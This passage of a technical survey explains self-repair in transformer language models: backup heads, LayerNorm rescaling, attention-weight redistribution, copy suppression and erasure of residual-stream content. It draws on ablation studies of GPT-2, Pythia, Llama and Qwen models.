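Measuring direct effects on a single logit could also miss some takeover. Besides promoting the answer, attention layer 18 may write information that later layers use. McGrath and colleagues note that the layer whose direct effect grows might replace this information too, and that testing this would require ablating several components at once.

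### Why a model would have backups

Wang and colleagues hypothesized, but did not test, that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that sets a random selection of activations to zero at each step. Training a network with parts of it repeatedly disabled could lead it to develop spare ones.

DeepMind had trained the Chinchilla model without dropout or stochastic depth, a related technique that skips whole layers at random. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the dropout hypothesis. It shows that compensation can occur without dropout, but dropout may still have played a part in GPT-2 Small, where the evidence concerns individual heads on a different task. The two studies may also be describing somewhat different effects, since much of the compensation in the Chinchilla model came from MLP layers that erased less. A more direct test would be to train the same architecture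 with and without dropout and compare the backup heads.

Instead of dropout, McGrath and colleagues proposed "natural dropout", the conjecture that training itself occasionally breaks components. They presented no evidence that this happens. One could look for components that suddenly stopped working between saved training checkpoints and check whether those in particular acquired backups. McGrath and colleagues also mention an alternative that others have suggested, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

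Rushing and Nanda consider an explanation that doesn't depend on damage during training. Under the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer slightly improves the current prediction. If that prediction is weaker than usual, a later layer might add more support for it, so self-repair would be a side effect of how the intact model works. They call the hypothesis speculative and their evidence preliminary. If it is right, later layers should behave more like the corrector described earlier than like a backup, so amplifying the name movers' output would be a useful test.

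## Compensation by rescaling: layer normalisation and softmax

The backup heads and attention layers described so far compensate by changing what they write after an ablation. Some of the measured compensation occurs without any such change. Removing a component's output usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides what is left by a smaller number. Every remaining contribution to the logits then grows, even if all the other components write exactly what they wrote in the clean run.

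### How a smaller stream raises the logit

Rushing and Nanda worked out the simplest case, in which the ablated component's output goes straight into the final stream and nothing downstream can respond. Leaving constants aside, the clean logit of a token is w · r/S, where S is the normalisation scale. If the ablation changes the component's output by Δc and the scale to S′, the new logit is

w · (r + Δc)/S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

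Subtracting the clean logit gives their formula:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

The first term is the amount by which rescaling increases the original logit. The second is the loss of the component's direct effect, scaled up by the same ratio. Suppose the logit is 15, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Measured self-repair is 0.29, more than half of the component's direct effect, even though no other component changed its output.

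Subtracting ΔDE from both sides of the formula shows what this kind of repair depends on:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) × (logit + ΔDE)

The apparent repair depends mostly on the size of the logit and very little on how much the ablated component contributed. With the same ratio and a logit of 5, it would be only 0.09. With a logit of 15 and a component that contributed 0.1, it would be 0.30, three times the component's contribution. If the ratio in the first example were above about 1.034, the logit would rise after the ablation.

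Why does the scale usually fall? It is proportional to the length of the stream vector (after LayerNorm has subtracted the mean). If c is the component's output and q is the rest of the stream, then

|q + c|² = |q|² + 2 q · c + |c|²

Zero ablation leaves only |q|², so the stream shrinks whether c points the same way as the rest of the stream or is at right angles to it. If c is at right angles to the rest and a fifth as long as the whole stream, the ratio is about 1.02. Resample ablation replaces c with another vector, which adds back a similar |c|² but probably doesn't line up with the rest of the stream. Any shrinkage then comes mainly from losing the alignment. Rushing and Nanda expect that alignment to be strongest where a head has a large direct effect, since other components are probably promoting the same token.

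### How much repair comes from rescaling

Rushing and Nanda tested this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, which they picked because it showed the effect well. They again looked only at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above one on 90.66% of those tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. These percentages measure how often the stream shrank, not by how much, but the worked example shows that even a 2% reduction can matter.

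Rushing and Nanda's clearest evidence comes from heads in the last layer. In the Pythia models, the attention and MLP layers of a block run in parallel. Both read the residual stream from before the block, so neither affects the other. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after a last-layer head. If the logit falls by less than the head's direct effect when the head is ablated, only the normalisation can be responsible. Rushing and Nanda found such shortfalls, and for one head, zero ablation could even raise the correct token's logit on tokens where the head's direct effect had been positive.

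Zero ablation shortened the final stream by around 5% for one last-layer head. If the stream in the worked example shrank that much, the logit would rise by about 0.26, which fits the observed result. But zero ablation doesn't always change the scale the most. For one last-layer head in GPT-2 Small, all three kinds of ablation changed it by similar amounts.

For heads in earlier layers, other components can respond too, so Rushing and Nanda separated the sources of self-repair. They subtracted the changes in downstream direct effects, measured with the clean scale, from the total self-repair and attributed the rest to the final normalisation. On average, across many layers and models, this remainder offset around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect. They treat the figure as evidence that normalisation causes some non-negligible self-repair, but not as a precise measurement of it.

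There are good reasons to be cautious about the 30% average. The ratio of repair to direct effect can take extreme values, so Rushing and Nanda capped it between 0% and 100% on each token before averaging. Raising negative values to 0% pushes the average up, while lowering values above 100% to 100% pushes it down. They say the result could partly mean that normalisation more than replaces the head's contribution on 30% of tokens, which is quite different from replacing 30% of it on every token.

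Rushing and Nanda sometimes describe the figure as the share of self-repair that normalisation explains, but they calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect. If self-repair restored 60% of a head's direct effect, and normalisation supplied 30 of those 60 percentage points, normalisation would account for half of the self-repair.

### Why two later studies found so little

Two 2026 studies of compensation checked whether rescaling could explain their results, and both concluded that it played a minor part. Ahmad and colleagues attributed at most 4.5% of the responses they audited to rescaling. They used a different intervention and measured a different quantity from those behind the 30% figure, so the two numbers don't necessarily conflict.

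They lowered the dose of the writer's output to −1 (a full swap to the opposite answer's value) instead of deleting it, and in some runs went well beyond −1. This adds a vector that opposes what is already in the stream. The stream gets shorter at first, but a large enough vector lengthens it again. In the three model families they audited, with 50 prompt pairs each, a full swap gave scale ratios between 0.99 and 1.08. The larger interventions gave ratios from 0.89 to 1.16, so the stream sometimes grew.

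They also measured the change in a single downstream unit's contribution, whereas Rushing and Nanda measured the shortfall in the whole logit. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.30 to a logit of 15, but it changes a unit's contribution of −0.6 by only −0.012. Even if the scale had changed by the same amount in both studies, it would have had a much smaller effect on the quantity measured in this one.

Their strongest case of rescaling was a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that opposed the correct answer by 2.86 on true statements. When they pushed the writer four times as far as a full swap, the neuron's contribution rose by 6.94. The scale ratio was 0.89, so rescaling alone would have reduced the neuron's opposition by about 0.31, or 4.5% of the rise. After a full swap, rescaling explained at most 0.6% of the change in any of the example units they checked. In half of the comparisons, it would have moved the unit's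 contribution the wrong way.

Ahmad and colleagues don't claim this result carries over to ablation. They say deletion does tend to shrink the stream, and experiments that delete components still need to control for that shrinkage. Their audit also covered only the final normalisation.

Gong and colleagues zero-ablated the three name movers in GPT-2 Small and ranked the other heads by how much more each one mattered afterwards. To remove rescaling, they recorded the scale at every LayerNorm in the clean run and reused those values in the ablated runs. Fixing the scales made the ranking better at separating the known backup heads from the rest. The chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head rose from 0.941 to 0.983.

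Freezing reduced the backups' increase in importance by about a fifth, from 0.076 to 0.062 on the study's scale. It lowered the other heads more, moving their average change from about zero to −0.030. Rescaling had apparently been making many uninvolved heads look more important than they were, which made the backups harder to pick out.

A rough calculation also shows that rescaling at the final normalisation can't explain why the model did so well without its name movers. Gong and colleagues found that the three heads directly contributed 2.52 of the 2.57 logits by which the correct name led. Without them, the lead would have been about 0.05 if nothing else had responded. For rescaling alone to produce the actual lead of 2.29, the scale would have had to fall by a factor of about forty.

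The studies are therefore compatible. Rescaling can make up a good part of the shortfall when a head's contribution is small relative to the logit, as it is for most heads on ordinary text. It can't do much when the ablated heads supplied nearly all of the quantity being measured, because little is left to enlarge.

### Telling rescaling from released erasure

Rescaling and anti-erasure can look identical from the logit alone. In the worked example, an eraser that stopped contributing −0.29 would also produce the 0.29 of repair.

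Looking at individual units helps, but the experimenter has to choose which scale to divide by. Suppose a unit contributes −0.6 in the clean run and its output never changes. If the experimenter divides by each run's own scale and the stream shrinks by 2%, the unit appears to contribute about −0.61. Its opposition looks slightly stronger, which is the reverse of released erasure. If the stream grows, the unit's opposition looks weaker. The stream can grow when the replacement vector is larger than the original, as in the Qwen example, or when the ablated component was writing against the rest of the stream.

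Ahmad and colleagues point out that rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number and so can't change its sign, yet their Qwen neuron went from −2.86 to +4.08. The final normalisation also multiplies every contribution by the same ratio, so it can't explain why one unit relaxes by half while its neighbours don't change. These checks are less useful for partial erasers, which may relax a little without crossing zero.

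Freezing the final normalisation scale at its clean value removes the ambiguity, because the change in the logit then equals the sum of the changes in the components' outputs, measured at the same scale in both runs. Apparent repair would drop to zero for the last-layer Pythia heads. Any repair that remained for an earlier head would have to come from changes in later components' outputs.

But rescaling may change what those components write. If an ablation shrinks the stream in front of an attention or MLP layer, that layer's own normalisation enlarges everything that is left. For example, a simple neuron might lower the correct token's logit without reading the ablated component's output. Its weighted input from the normalised stream is −1.0 and its bias is 1.5, so its activation is 0.5. If rescaling enlarges the input by 2%, the activation becomes −1.02 + 1.5 = 0.48, and the neuron lowers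 the logit slightly less. Freezing only the final scale would leave this change in place, and the change would look like released erasure.

Whether to freeze the earlier scales too depends on what the experimenter wants to know. With them frozen, later components can respond only to changes in the stream's content, which is better for testing whether a suspected eraser reads a particular writer. But normalisation is part of the model, so freezing hides a real effect if a component influences later layers by changing the size of the stream. Freezing also leaves the size of later layers' inputs uncorrected, so those layers may receive vectors unlike any they saw in training. With the earlier scales free, the experiment shows what the model does when the component is missing, but it mixes responses to changed content with responses to rescaling. Running it both ways would at least show how much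 the result depends on the choice.

Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing LayerNorm or avoiding zero ablation. The second is the weaker safeguard, because the residual stream still shrank on about 90% of the selected tokens when they resample-ablated head 11.2.

### Redistribution inside an attention head

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a related effect inside attention heads. Comparing the query with each key gives one score per position, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The weights add up to one, so if one score falls, the weights on the other positions must rise.

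Suppose a head gives two positions equal scores and a third a much lower one, so that the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The values at these positions are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If an experimenter removes either of the first two scores, the softmax gives all the weight to the other of those two positions. The value there is 1, so the output doesn't change. If the experimenter removes both scores, the weight goes to the third position and the output falls to 0. Neither score seems to matter when tested alone, although together they determine the whole output.

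Methods that use gradients instead of ablation have the same blind spot. Edin and colleagues show that the effect on a logit z of a small change in the score a of position j is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ), summed over the other positions k

where s is a position's weight and g is how much the logit would rise per unit of extra weight there. In the example, g is the same at the two positions that have any weight, so the gradient is zero. The logit would still respond strongly if the weights themselves could change independently.

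To see whether this happens in practice, Edin and colleagues looked at the most influential attention weights in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g. Every input contained such cases, with averages ranging from 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest scores together in these cases consistently had more effect than the sum of their separate effects. The counts depend on thresholds they chose for convenience, and they tested only cases that met these conditions. The results support the mechanism, but they don't show how much of the compensation seen after ablating a whole head comes from it.

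The effect matters most for components that influence where later heads attend. If an earlier head writes something that raises the first position's score, ablating that head may change nothing, because the later head gets the same information from the second position. Rushing and Nanda's measure of self-repair would miss this if the earlier head had no direct effect to restore.

Redistribution of attention weight can also produce what looks like a backup. Suppose the head attends equally to two positions, with values of −1 and +1 for the correct token, so its total contribution is zero. If an ablation upstream removes the first position's attention score, all the weight moves to the second position and the head contributes +1. Half of that change comes from losing the opposing value and half from the extra weight on the supporting one, but if we measured only the head's total, all of it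 would look like new support.

An experimenter could prevent redistribution by holding the attention weights at their clean values. Edin and colleagues object to a similar step in an earlier attribution method because it discards a component's influence on where heads attend. They instead adjust the gradient to approximate the effect of several scores changing together, and they hold the normalisation scale fixed. In a test on yes-or-no questions with a small Llama model, dropping the fixed scale cut their method's accuracy score from 0.69 to 0.36, while dropping the softmax adjustment cut it only to 0.68. Normalisation was the bigger problem in that test, though for one Qwen model the score rose without the fixed scale.

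Whether to test scores together or separately depends on the intervention. If ablating an earlier component would lower both scores, their joint effect matters, but if it would lower only one, the unchanged output is the correct result. Edin and colleagues assumed that all the interacting scores would change, and acknowledge that this can be wrong. It is difficult to work out which scores a component many layers earlier affects, because the number of paths from it to the later heads grows exponentially with depth.

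## Suppressing heads and neurons that relax when their target is removed

Some components that change their output after an ablation were opposing the ablated component before its removal. Like the partial eraser in the earlier table, these later components stop opposing their target once it is gone, but nothing replaces the ablated component's function. This is the anti-erasure that Rushing and Nanda describe.

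Anti-erasure can restore at most what the erasers were removing in the clean run, whereas takeover has no such limit. If an eraser contributed −0.7 logits before the ablation and the network restored 1.2, at least 0.5 must have come from something else. An experimenter who knows which components opposed the writer can therefore calculate, before ablating anything, the most that anti-erasure could restore.

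### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small, one of the two heads that oppose the correct name in the indirect object task, is the best-understood example of such a component. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall and colleagues studied its behavior on ordinary web text. *All's Fair in Love and Love*, by McDougall, Conmy and Rushing, uses the example "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" as the next word, because words that have already occurred often occur again. This prediction, present in the residual stream at "and", shapes the head's query, and the head attends back to the earlier "love". It then writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. When the head is ablated, the model completes the phrase with "love".

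McDougall and colleagues used the head's weights to test its attention and suppression separately. They built a query from each token's unembedding vector, as if the model were predicting only that token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the query matched the same token's key better than any other key. They then calculated the head's output if it attended only to a given token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

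To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything else it does. At each position, they kept only what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowers that token's own logit. They then compared the model's output probabilities with those of the clean run, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

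effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head's direct effect mean-ablated)

D is the average KL divergence from the clean run. The result was 76.9%, so by this measure copy suppression reproduces about three quarters of the head's effect on the output. Measured instead by the absolute change in the model's loss on each token, copy suppression explained only 45%. The procedure also isn't very specific to copy suppression, since at least one version of it preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads.

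In a stricter test, the researchers let the head's attention to each earlier token depend only on how strongly the residual stream pointed along that token's unembedding direction. Only 25% of the effect survived. That share rose to 61% when they included related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token. So the head suppresses predicted tokens, but its attention depends on more than the prediction.

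### Whether suppressors respond to what they suppress

After the name movers were ablated, the two negative heads supplied 39% of the compensation among attention heads. This is anti-erasure only if the name movers' output makes the negative heads oppose the correct name. To test this, McDougall and colleagues changed only what the negative heads receive from the name movers, replacing it with the name movers' output on a sentence with unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with average differences in attention of 0.08 and 0.0006.

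The researchers also added scaled copies of name mover 9.9's output to the negative heads' queries, and the heads' attention to the correct name rose with the size of the addition. The same happened when the researchers added only the part of the output along that name's unembedding direction. This graded response resembles the standing, proportional opposition that Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight.

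Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found a similar dependence in the Pythia models. They studied retrieval heads, which find a name in the text and copy it, much as name movers do. They removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads. Copy-suppression heads relaxed, while backup heads barely changed or contributed slightly less. Losing the retrieval heads' direct input is therefore enough to make the suppression heads relax, but not to make the backup heads contribute more.

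Suppressors can compensate for one another too. If an experimenter ablates head 10.7, the prediction it would have reduced reaches head 11.10 at full strength, and 11.10 suppresses it more. McDougall and colleagues could explain up to half of 10.7's indirect effect this way. An ablation can understate how much an eraser removes, for the same reason it understates the importance of a writer with a backup.

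### How much repair is released suppression

Whether 39% is typical is another matter, since it comes from one task in one small model. Gupta and colleagues divided self-repair on the same task in larger models into three parts:

repair = released suppression + response of other components + rescaling

The first part, released suppression, is the change in the copy-suppression heads' contributions, measured at the clean scale. The second part is the net change in every other head and MLP layer outside the ablated set. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten most important retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which released suppression contributed 0.32 and the other components 0.51. The copy-suppression heads had lowered the answer's logit by 0.41 in the clean run, so the ablation removed more than three quarters of their suppression.

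In six Pythia models, they removed about 0.8 logits of direct support from each, with these results:

| Pythia model | Support removed | Released suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Rescaling | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.171 | −0.010 | 0.120 | −0.067 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.106 | −0.085 | 0.045 | −0.226 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.754 | −0.002 | 0.028 | −0.027 |
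| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.476 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.068 | 0.085 | 0.009 | 0.561 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.073 | 0.049 | 0.581 |

A negative value in the last column means that the model favoured the correct name more after the ablation than before it.

Released suppression replaced 73% of the lost support in the smallest model and 9% in the largest. Part of the difference arises because release can restore only as much as the suppressors were taking away, which was about 1.1 logits at 410M and only 0.2 at 12B. But release did not decline steadily with size. It was close to zero at 1B and 1.4B, where other heads restored nearly all of the lost support or more.

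A further experiment suggests why the 1B suppressors hardly changed. Gupta and colleagues held the model's main backup head at its clean output, which should have removed most of the 1.1 logits that other heads had added. The logit difference fell only 0.1 below its value in the ordinary ablation. When they also held the suppressors at their clean outputs, it fell by a further 0.94, to 0.815 below the clean run, which was slightly more than the support removed. The backup head may normally restore the prediction before the suppressors read it, so that they relax only when the backup can't respond. If so, the release measured in an ordinary ablation depends on which other components have already compensated.

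The figures for released suppression may also underestimate total anti-erasure, because the researchers counted only two suppressors per model, chosen by tests of their weights. Any other head that opposed the answer and then relaxed would be counted under "other heads", and a neuron that did the same would be counted under "MLP layers", so neither column measures takeover alone.

### Lowering a prediction and clearing a direction

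Copy suppression nearly meets all four criteria for deliberate erasure. The suppressing head opposes the writer in the clean run, its opposition depends on the writer's output, it targets particular tokens, and the pattern in its weights covers far too much of the vocabulary to be chance. But copy suppression differs from the memory management that Elhage and colleagues proposed, which would clear a direction for reuse.

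The difference is that the prediction reaches head 10.7 through its query, so it affects where the head attends. What the head writes comes from the value at the token's earlier occurrence, so it can't suppress a predicted token that hasn't occurred in the text, however strongly the stream points to that token. It also doesn't subtract exactly what the earlier components wrote. In the indirect object task, the two negative heads leave the correct name as the model's top prediction.

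There is also little sign that anything reuses the cleared space. Most of head 10.7's effect on the loss comes directly through the logits, and only one block follows its own. A more natural explanation is that the head lowers the model's confidence. McDougall and colleagues found that it spreads probability over more tokens and makes the model less overconfident, while most heads do the opposite. They caution that this could be incidental. In their data, the head worsens almost as many predictions as it improves, so any benefit must be the net effect of both.

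Another possibility is that such heads form to correct earlier heads that copy too readily. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models from 160M to 1B on the indirect object task over the course of training. Early on, the models preferred the repeated name ("John" in the usual example), partly because of copying heads. At this stage, the head that later suppresses "John" in the 160M model gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, as the model recovered, it gave the second mention 85%. Putting only that head's final weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap in logit difference between the early and fully trained models. The same procedure closed 68% and 41% of the gap in the two larger models.

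Copying therefore came before suppression, as the correction theory predicts. But the order doesn't establish that the suppressing head reads what the copying heads write, and unlike 10.7, this head lowers the wrong name. Gupta and colleagues have more suggestive evidence about heads that lower the right one. Using the logit lens, which unembeds the stream after each layer, they found that the four smaller models favoured the correct name over the wrong one more strongly in the middle layers than at the output. Across training, suppression broadly followed the size of this overshoot. They didn't manipulate either quantity, though, and the overshoot disappeared when they compared the correct name with the average of all other tokens instead of the wrong name.

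This kind of suppression targets tokens that the model predicts and that already appear in the text, whether or not they are correct. Campregher's *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* examined heads that seemed to promote known facts over contradictory statements in the prompt. The results suggest that these heads suppress copying in general, and strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts. The suppressed word may also not exactly match the one in the text. In GPT-2 Small, the word that head 10.7 suppresses most is often a close relative of the one it attends to, such as "prison" when it attends to "prisons".

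### Neurons that oppose a head

McGrath and colleagues had found whole MLP layers in the Chinchilla model that lowered the leading token's logit, and Rushing and Nanda looked for individual neurons that do this in other models. In Pythia-160M, they resample-ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the last MLP layer. For each of the 2% of tokens on which that layer repaired the most, they found the neuron whose contribution rose the most. On most of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the clean run and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole often raised the logit strongly, so measuring only its total effect would have hidden the erasure.

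The head's position makes a causal link easy to establish. Attention and MLP layers run in parallel within each Pythia block, so no other component can respond to head 10.11 before the last MLP layer reads the stream. A neuron in that layer can therefore change only because it reads what the head wrote or because normalisation rescaled its input.

The sign of the neuron's clean contribution is also more informative here than a head's would be. Pythia's neurons are ungated and their activations are rarely much below zero, so a neuron's effect on a given token is almost entirely positive or almost entirely negative. If an opposing neuron's contribution rises, the neuron must have become less active. A gated neuron's contribution can take either sign, as with the one in Qwen that went from opposing the correct answer to supporting it.

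But the selection method somewhat favours this result. A neuron with a low clean contribution has more room to rise, so choosing the neurons that rise most tends to pick ones that started out negative. Ahmad and colleagues point out that earlier studies found their compensators by ablating first and then ranking components by how much they changed. A fairer test would choose the opposing neurons from clean runs and then count how many relax.

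Rushing and Nanda also measured how concentrated the repair was in four models. They ablated one late head in each and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. For head 30.8 of Llama-7B, the top repairing neuron restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of these tokens. If all 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer had shared a complete repair equally, each would have restored less than 0.01%.

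Concentrated repair isn't necessarily erasure. In the other three models, the top repairing neurons typically opposed the correct token in the clean run. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron did on average. The neurons ranked below it presumably repaired in some other way, perhaps by adding support for the correct token.

A few large changes account for only part of what the layer does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons barely changed, while the other 40% shifted by small amounts that partly cancelled. If five neurons together added 0.4 logits and thousands of others subtracted 0.1, the net repair would be 0.3, and the five would seem to explain more than all of it. In Pythia-410M, the top thousand repairing neurons, about a quarter of the layer, made up only around half of the total movement.

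The important neurons also differ from one text to another. For head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of the selected tokens, so no small fixed group erases the head's output everywhere. But 16% is about fifty times the rate expected if the top ten were drawn at random from the layer's 3,072 neurons, so some neurons clearly recur.

Rushing and Nanda suggest a connection with suppression neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 models. These neurons lower the probabilities of a group of related tokens. If each neuron opposes its own group, it will compensate for a head's removal only when that head promotes a token in the group. Sorting the results by promoted token would test this, because the same neurons should then reappear much more often.

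### What a logit leaves out

These experiments all measure erasure by its effect on one logit or on the difference between two. Suppose a head writes a vector with length 3 along the correct token's direction and length 4 perpendicular to it, for a total length of 5. A suppressor that cancels 70% of the part along the token's direction also cancels 70% of the head's effect on the logit. But the vector left in the stream is still 4.1 long, or 82% of its original length, and any later component that reads the perpendicular part receives all of it.

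If a component instead cancelled 70% of the part at right angles, the remaining vector would be only about 3.2 long. This would remove more of the head's output, but the logit wouldn't change as long as the scale stayed fixed. So when a component opposes a token in the clean run and relaxes once its target is ablated, we have good evidence of erasure along an output direction, but we learn almost nothing about the rest of the target's output.

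The rest can affect what the model does. McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' influence on head 10.7's attention into a part along the correct name's unembedding direction and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part contributed slightly more. They don't know what it represents, and we can't tell from the 39% figure whether any later component removes it.

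## Evidence of erasure in runs without ablation

Two studies first looked in ordinary runs of a model for later components that remove what earlier ones wrote. Both compared whole vectors in the residual stream instead of contributions to a logit, so they could detect the removal of content that has no direct effect on the next token. They intervened only afterwards, to find out what caused the opposition they had measured.

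### A head whose output disappears

Janiak and colleagues studied GELU-4L, a small model with four layers, eight attention heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. To track how much of a component's output is still in the stream, they defined the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = a · b / |b|²

Here b is the writer's output, and a is the vector compared with it. If a is the residual stream, a ratio of 1 means all of b is present, and a ratio of 0 means the stream has nothing along b's direction. If a is another component's output, a ratio of −0.3 means that component cancels 30% of b. The stream's ratio is the sum of the ratios for everything written to it, just as a logit is the sum of the components' shares.

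They computed the ratio for every component on 300 random samples of the model's training data. Head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) stood out. Its ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there until the end of layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in that layer consistently wrote against L0H2's output, and together they removed 90.7% of it.

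The 90.7% is a median, with quartiles of 70% and 113%, so in at least a quarter of cases the six heads wrote more than enough to cancel the output completely.

Compensation for an ablation can't explain these figures, because there was no ablation. But L0H2 and the layer-2 heads might all be responding to the same feature of the text.

To rule that out, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the stream only where the six heads compute their value vectors. The heads' queries and keys and all other components still received it. With this path cut, the ratio after the layer-2 heads was 0.91 instead of 0.12. The researchers estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on the path.

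Unlike an ordinary ablation, this removed the signal but left the erasers' target in place. The heads opposed the writer in the clean run, but wrote almost nothing along the writer's direction once the signal was gone. This pattern fits erasers, but not correctors or common-cause opponents.

With the path cut, the ratio fell again after layer 2, so later components also remove some of L0H2's output. They may be compensating for the disabled erasers, much as head 11.10 in GPT-2 Small suppresses more when head 10.7 is missing.

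### Misleading attributions

Janiak and colleagues also measured how much the erasure distorts direct logit attribution. At every position in 30 text samples, they calculated what L0H2 and the erasing heads contributed to the difference between the logits of the model's top two tokens. For the erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that came from reading L0H2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.702, and the fitted line had a slope of −0.613, so for each logit that L0H2 appeared to add, the erasing heads took away about 0.61.

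The researchers then wrote four prompts on which attribution gives L0H2 undeserved credit. One is "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". The model predicts "bottom" over "top" by 1.07 logits, and attribution credits L0H2 with favouring "bottom". But the credit stayed the same when they replaced the head's input with 300 random samples of unrelated text, so L0H2 can't be using the sentence to predict "bottom". The same replacement severely affected four other heads with high attribution scores on these prompts.

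This insensitivity is separate from erasure, although Janiak and colleagues treat it as a sign of erasure. An erased head's attribution would still change with a new input if the head's output depended on the text, and a fixed output would keep the same attribution even if nothing erased it. The prompts do show that L0H2 writes nearly the same amount along certain token directions regardless of the text, which complicates the case for erasure.

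### Information or a constant offset

Suppose that L0H2's output consists of a constant part m, the same for every text, and a varying part v. Heads that cancelled only m would remove an offset and leave all the information about the text in place. If m is three times as long as v and at right angles to it, the projection ratio would still fall to 0.1. The table shows this example with illustrative numbers.

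| What the erasing heads cancel | What is left | Projection ratio | Mean-centred ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the constant part | v | 0.1 | 1 |
| 90% of the whole output | 0.1(m + v) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only the varying part | m | 0.9 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same projection ratio, close to the one in GELU-4L, although the heads remove none of the information in one row and most of it in the other. In the third row, the heads remove all of it, and the ratio barely changes.

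Neither cutting the value path nor the correlation of −0.702 settles the matter. Cutting the value path is a form of zero ablation, so it removes m along with v. The correlation could be negative even if L0H2 wrote a fixed vector and the erasing heads wrote back part of it with the sign reversed. The attributions cover many different pairs of tokens, and a fixed vector favours "bottom" over "top" by one amount and "State" over "University" by another, so the attributions of L0H2 and the erasing heads would still vary in opposite directions from pair to pair.

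To separate the two cases, an experimenter could average L0H2's output over many texts and subtract the average to get v, then centre the residual stream r in the same way. The mean-centred ratio is

(r − r̄) · v / |v|²

where r̄ is the average stream. If this ratio stayed near 1 after layer 2, the heads would be removing only the offset. If it fell towards 0, they would be removing information as well. Other components may respond to the same words as L0H2 and raise the ratio, so the useful comparison is between its values just before and just after the layer-2 heads. The causal test also needs repeating with only v subtracted from the heads' value inputs. If they stopped opposing v, they must have been reading it.

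The choice of average matters too. The replacement texts had the same number of tokens as the originals, so L0H2 always wrote at the same position. Its output might not depend on the words but still carry information about position. Using a separate average for each position would remove that information along with the true constant. Running the test once with separate averages and once with a single average over all positions would show which kind of information the heads remove, if any.

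In larger models, later layers are known to cancel massive activations, which are extreme and nearly constant values in a few entries of the stream at a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced them through models from the Llama and Qwen families in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early layers add the values, which dominate the stream at those tokens until late layers write values of similar size with the opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 72 attention and MLP layers in total, the 14th layer adds the extreme values, and the 70th and 72nd remove them.

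Between the writing and the removal, normalisation turns the stream at these tokens into a nearly constant input, which Sun and colleagues describe as working like extra parameters of the model. Attention heads can use this input to create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. The model therefore writes something, uses it through most of its layers and then removes it, as Janiak and colleagues' definition requires, but the removal takes away very little information about the text.

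*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had already studied these values in LLaMA2-7B and 13B by setting them to zero in one intervention and to their averages in another. The paper concludes that they act as fixed biases that the models need but that hardly depend on the input. L0H2 could be a smaller version of the same thing.

### Layers that write against the stream

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied a cruder measure to every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. On ten maths problems, they computed the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it adds to. After a short positive stretch near the start, the similarity was mostly negative for the rest of the first half of the model, then turned positive around the middle. They interpret negative values as erasure and positive ones as strengthening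 of existing features. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) adopts the same interpretation and uses the point where the sign changes to estimate how much of its depth a model uses.

But a negative similarity to the whole stream doesn't identify a writer. It could also come from general shrinkage, which the next normalisation would undo. Csordás and colleagues also caution that the interpretation may not carry over well to features that overlap in superposition, and that when a layer erases one feature while writing another, only the erasure will be visible.

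The pattern is also roughly the reverse of what Gerstner and Schütze found in neuron weights, where early layers tended to strengthen the directions they read and the last layers tended to oppose them. Both results can be true, since a neuron can oppose the one direction it reads while its layer as a whole strengthens the stream, but neither can replace the other as a measure of erasure.

### Adjacent layers that oppose each other

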